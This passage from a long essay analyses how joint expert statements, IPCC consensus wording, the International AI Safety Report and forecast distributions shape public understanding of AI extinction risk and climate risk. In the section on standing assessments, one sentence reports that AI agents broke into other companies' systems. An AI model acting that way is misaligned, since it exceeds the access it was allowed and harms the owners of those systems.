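Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, about six weeks before the statement, and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, a few days after it. The share who worried "a fair amount" about AI in their daily lives rose from 21 to 24 percent, and the share who did not worry at all fell from 27 to 24. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Between the two polls, Hinton left Google and Altman testified before the Senate, so even this small change may not be due to the statement. The change resembles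 the small effect that consensus messages had on people's own worries about climate change.

Many more people agreed with the statement than were worried about AI. In June, an estimated 59 percent agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. When pollsters asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the average was 26 percent. An estimated 13 percent of people would have answered exactly zero. Members of the public who agree with the statement can therefore differ about the risk as much as its signers do. The Harvard audience described earlier became much more worried over one evening, but its agreement with the statement barely rose.

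People who rejected the statement often objected to its comparison of AI with other dangers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that many argued other threats were more imminent, and that 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The drafters had mentioned pandemics and nuclear war to convey how seriously to take AI, but some readers took this as a ranking and disputed it.

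Like the Pew survey described earlier, these polls recorded only people's own views, so they can't show whether the statement changed the public message.

Individual experts do not seem to have converged. That same week, the newsletter *AI #14* listed the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Andrew Ng among the people who weren't worried about AI killing everyone. It also listed Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who signed "Pacing the Frontier" three years later as an OpenAI employee. He may have changed his mind, or he may want the tools for a slowdown without expecting extinction. Zvi believes many people have become less concerned since 2023, and suggests asking the original signers to reaffirm the sentence.

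Krueger, who started the extinction statement, has gone well beyond it when speaking for himself. In the joint text, the risk deserves priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger (2026) puts it above everything else in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. He told the Canadian parliamentarians that superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody intervened, and that every nation should make slowing or pausing AI its first foreign policy priority. Nothing suggests that he is exaggerating. He holds a stronger view than the one he could get hundreds of colleagues to sign, and signing didn't oblige him to keep his own view private.

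Hinton did something similar in September 2026, when he told reporters and members of Congress that there was perhaps a year left to act. He also co-signed a paper with many other researchers that month. The warning and the paper make different claims, so the difference between them doesn't measure how far a famous expert goes when he speaks alone. How long governments have to act depends partly on how slowly they work, so a person can believe that little time is left and still agree with every word of a more measured scientific text. To detect exaggeration, or a co-author's restraint, one would need Hinton's answer and the group's answer to the same question.

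A joint statement therefore adds a view to the debate without stopping others from expressing theirs. This seriously limits a norm meant to stop people from misstating risks, but it also protects experts who honestly hold unusual views.

Some people who shared the signers' concern worried in 2023 that the campaign had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, then by 2028 the public would have seen many benefits from AI and some familiar harms but nothing close to extinction, and the politicians who had taken up the cause would look foolish. The danger might become acute only then, when leaders were less willing to listen again. Those who held this view recommended saying plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and not mistaking a list of famous signers for agreement across the field. Others replied that AI would keep doing such impressive things that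 nobody would laugh at the early warnings. The worried group answered that useful and apparently harmless systems might make people dismiss the danger altogether.

The 22-word extinction statement gives no date, so it can't fail the way a dated forecast can. That protects the signers' record more than their reputation, because readers who learned from headlines that extinction was near will feel misled if it doesn't come, whatever the statement's wording. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a new warning despite the feared backlash, and two of those companies had endorsed it. But these employees were insiders reacting to what they saw at work. Nobody seems to have repeated the June 2023 questions to find out whether the wider public has become more or less willing to believe such warnings.

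## Case histories: standing assessments and published ranges

Most joint statements are published only once. A *standing assessment* is a recurring report by an appointed panel that speaks for a field. The panel returns to the same questions every few years, so it can correct its earlier answers, and outsiders can compare those answers with what happened.

### The moratorium before Asilomar

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which Bostrom and colleagues cite as a way out of the curse, began in July 1974 with a letter from eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and broadly agreed on conditions for resuming the work, with stronger containment for riskier experiments. The US National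 Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the laboratories it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the work seemed safer than many had feared.

Any laboratory with the technique could have gone ahead, so this was a unilateralist situation. But an agreement about research is easier to keep than one about public messages. Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little until she published, which would have exposed her. An expert who breaks an agreement about warnings gets attention at once, and her colleagues can't prove she broke it, because she may believe the 30 percent she announced.

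Delaying warnings also does a different kind of harm from delaying research. A laboratory that waits seven months loses that much work, but if experts agree to say nothing alarming for that long, the public loses whatever evidence the alarmed ones had. The conference is therefore a better model for public warnings than the moratorium, because the people who came to it argued about the risks before they published a common position.

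Scientists in a field can agree about a danger and still be too cautious. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter, but by the time of the conference he wanted the moratorium lifted. The feared outbreaks never happened, though the signers hadn't exaggerated, since they had described the hazards as potential.

### How the climate panel agrees on a sentence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, has published major assessments since 1990. Its authors send their drafts out for several rounds of comment. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), they answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing. They also write a short Summary for Policymakers, which is the part most people read about. Governments comment on the summary once more and then meet to approve it. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* defines "approval"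 as detailed line-by-line discussion and agreement. The full report gets a less detailed endorsement.

Line-by-line agreement among governments resembles a joint statement that any signer can block. In one recent negotiation, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Objections don't always succeed. In 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to calling human influence on the climate unequivocal, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the panel's language. The delegates kept the word but applied it to the warming of "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". Germany wanted stronger wording and asked why the authors called some findings "virtually certain" when they could state them as facts.

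The authors also have to use fixed terms. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), they first judge how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. They can then state their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high. If the evidence supports a probability, they can use a likelihood term instead. "Virtually certain" means at least 99 percent, "very likely" at least 90, "likely" at least 66, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1.

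These terms make it harder for one author to exaggerate by choosing a strong adjective, because colleagues can ask for the evidence behind "very likely". But like a joint statement, they can also hide disagreement. An author who puts the probability at 70 percent and one who puts it at 95 percent can both accept "likely". *Uncertainty* adds that people need specialised knowledge to understand such language.

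### An ice sheet drops out of the range

The panel's fourth assessment, in 2007, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The third, in 2001, had projected a rise of up to 88 centimetres. The upper limit fell even though observers had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, change much faster than the models predicted.

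In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues describe four ways the authors could have handled the models' flaws. They could have used the models and explained the flaws, presented several rough estimates side by side, or called their figures a probable lower bound. Instead, they added up the contributions they could calculate reasonably well and assumed that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant. In effect, evidence that the models underestimated the danger led the authors to leave the possibility of faster ice flow out of their estimate.

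Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) objected in *The Limits of Consensus* that the panel's search for agreement drew attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then focused on the published numbers. They wanted governments to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down. In passages reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they also pointed out that the panel could have surveyed experts about West Antarctica when the models failed.

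Solomon, Alley and three colleagues, a group that included authors of the assessment, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that this was misleading. They denied that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk, and pointed to the summary's warning that faster ice flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres and that nobody could exclude larger values. Oppenheimer and colleagues answered in their *Response* (2008) that readers notice numbers and often ignore qualifications, and that people were already citing 59 centimetres as the maximum without any caveat.

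Oppenheimer and colleagues have the better argument about the public message, because a warning in the text does little if the figure that everyone repeats leaves it out. It is less clear whether the search for consensus caused the omission. Several authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgment possible at the time, and a scientist writing alone would also have lacked a reliable model. No government removed the ice sheet from the range, so the line-by-line approval was not to blame.

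Later assessments handled extremes differently. The 2010 guidance told authors to report the unlikely extremes of a distribution, called its tails, where these matter for decisions. For the highest emissions, the projected rise by 2100 went from 26–59 centimetres in the fourth assessment to 52–98 in the fifth (2013) and 63–101 in the sixth (2021), though the scenarios were not identical. The sixth also could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100. It presented longer-term estimates above 15 metres that it could not rule out either, as Turner et al. (2023) recount in *Illustrative Multi-Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea Level Rise*. A panel can report an extreme possibility without making it the headline figure. Even these ranges may be too low. *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), the campaign group ICCI's summary of a recent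 paper, notes that ice-sheet models still miss some processes.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level range belongs to a wider pattern. They argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a calm one, because people in their profession prize restraint and distrust emotion. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". One of their examples is the third assessment's projection that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, when it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models projected, and the panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

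They also interviewed scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many climate scenarios the authors published milder estimates than their own best guesses, because they wanted to protect their credibility. This is only his impression of what other people believed, but if he is right, and they did it so that people would heed later warnings, they were softening.

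An episode from 1992 shows why scientists might be afraid to sound alarmed. That February, NASA scientists measured high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone and warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic in the spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds needed for the reactions did not form, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, although the scientists had reported the danger honestly. After this criticism, a NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole did appear in 2011.

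Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, describes a slower version of this pressure. After John Mercer warned in a 1978 paper that West Antarctica's ice could disintegrate, Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called it alarmist as more authoritative, although it was not obvious who was right.

The evidence of a general bias is weaker than the examples suggest. Brysse and colleagues draw on a few earlier comparisons, several of which use overlapping data. They also acknowledge that the first assessment was an exception, because its projections of temperature and sea level were too high. The errors are also connected, since an ocean that absorbs more heat than expected expands more and raises sea level.

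Newer comparisons are more favourable to the panel. Plaisance (2025), in *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, reports that the panel's mid-1990s projection of almost 8 centimetres over thirty years came close to the observed rise of nearly 9. But the projection underestimated ice-sheet melting, so its accuracy was partly luck. For 2007 to 2022, the fifth assessment projected about 4 millimetres a year, slightly more than the 3.7 that satellites measured. The panel seems to have understated some dangers, especially from ice, but it has not consistently understated sea-level rise.

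Brysse and colleagues also suggest that groups of scientists may avoid drama more than individuals do. They note that several individual estimates published soon after the fourth assessment were higher than the panel's, with the highest reaching two metres. This is weak support, because the highest of several estimates usually exceeds the group's figure and the later researchers had newer evidence. A fairer test would be to ask the panel's authors for private estimates before they met, then compare the median with the published range.

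### Two ways to report disagreement about AI

Governments commissioned a standing assessment of AI at a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, but the writers have the final say over the text, so a delegation can't strike out a sentence as it can at the climate panel. This also means that governments haven't agreed to every line of the report.

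The report gives a wide range of outcomes instead of one message. Its outlook to 2030 runs from AI progress stalling to speeding up sharply, and it describes experts as divided over whether people could lose control of AI systems. A single alarmed contributor can add a possibility to such a text but can't make it the conclusion, and neither can the chair, who signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

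But a range without proportions gives readers little idea of how many experts hold each view. "Some experts consider this likely" could mean 2 percent of the field or 40 percent. If one eccentric expert is enough to justify the word "some", that expert has disproportionate influence. A reporter can also cite the same respected report for either end of the range, much as newspapers once gave equal space to both sides of the climate debate.

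The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by publishing the distribution of its panel's forecasts. Suppose the twenty honest experts from the theory section form such a panel, and the middle half of their answers lies between about 5 and 18 percent. The table shows how the figures the panel could publish would change if one expert with an ordinary credence decided to answer 99 percent.

| Published figure | All twenty honest | One expert answers 99% |
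|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 11% |
| Upper end of the middle half | 18% | 20% |
| Average | 13% | 17% |
| Highest answer | 42% | 99% |

If an institute reports the full range of its members' forecasts, a member who exaggerates can set the upper end. He gains almost nothing by exaggerating if it reports only the median and the middle half. But this also reduces the influence of an honest outlier, who may have evidence that the others lack. A distribution includes her number but not her reasons, so the panel also needs to publish the reasons and let members revise their forecasts after reading them.

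A distribution is also harder to report as news. "Half of the panel's answers fall between 5 and 18 percent" takes longer to grasp than "experts warn of extinction", and readers who remember a single number may remember the wrong one. The figures are also only as representative as the panel.

Standing assessments are also slow. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, the climate panel's last two cycles took about six and a half years each, and governments have failed to agree on a timetable for the seventh. The physical-science authors were collecting expert comments on their first draft until 2 October 2026. The AI report appears about once a year, and its writers published two shorter updates in late 2025. Even so, the February 2026 edition came out five months before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies'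 systems. A journalist who wanted an expert's view that week had to call an individual. Standing assessments therefore do the least to limit the influence of extreme voices when news is breaking and the public is paying most attention.

Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed replacing some full climate assessments with shorter reports by small groups, perhaps even competing teams. Shorter reports would be quicker, and a second team might report what the first had left out, but competing teams would also give the public two official estimates. Viscusi's respondents tended towards the higher of two conflicting risk estimates, so the more alarming team might set the message.

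### Several spokespeople instead of one

Panels could also respond to breaking news directly. In *Beyond the lone voice* (2025), an essay in Frontiers in Communication, Yudin argues that institutions should stop relying on one figurehead and have four to six specialists brief the public together. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many Americans treated Anthony Fauci as the voice of science. When the advice on masks changed, critics accused him of backtracking, although committees had written much of the official guidance. Yudin expects that if a rotating panel announced such changes, people would see them as a field learning from new evidence. The panel members would also share the abuse that drives some scientists out of public debate.

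Yudin wants the panel to say which questions remain open and which the evidence has settled, and to present minority views in proportion. This would correct the main weakness of the phrase "some experts". The essay supports the proposal with an argument and analogies, but it includes no test comparing panels with single speakers.

Whether a panel dilutes an extreme voice depends on which views the audience takes away. In the illustrative field with a median credence of 10 percent, about 9 percent of experts put the risk above 30 percent, so a single spokesperson picked at random has a 9 percent chance of being one of them. If an institution picks five, the chance that at least one is above 30 percent rises to 37 percent, but the chance that the panel's median is above 30 percent falls to 0.6 percent. The panel therefore protects listeners who follow its median but makes matters worse for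 those who remember only the most frightening speaker. An institution could help by opening each briefing with the median and the number of members who disagree with it.

Yudin also proposes a public register in which qualified experts record their views on specific questions and update them as evidence arrives. Journalists could consult it within minutes, which they can't do with a climate assessment. It would also give experts a dated record to cite if they are accused of exaggerating. But registration would be voluntary and under real names, so experts who already avoid interviews might avoid the register too. Yudin concedes that some people will pick out disagreements from a panel as readily as they do from a single spokesperson.
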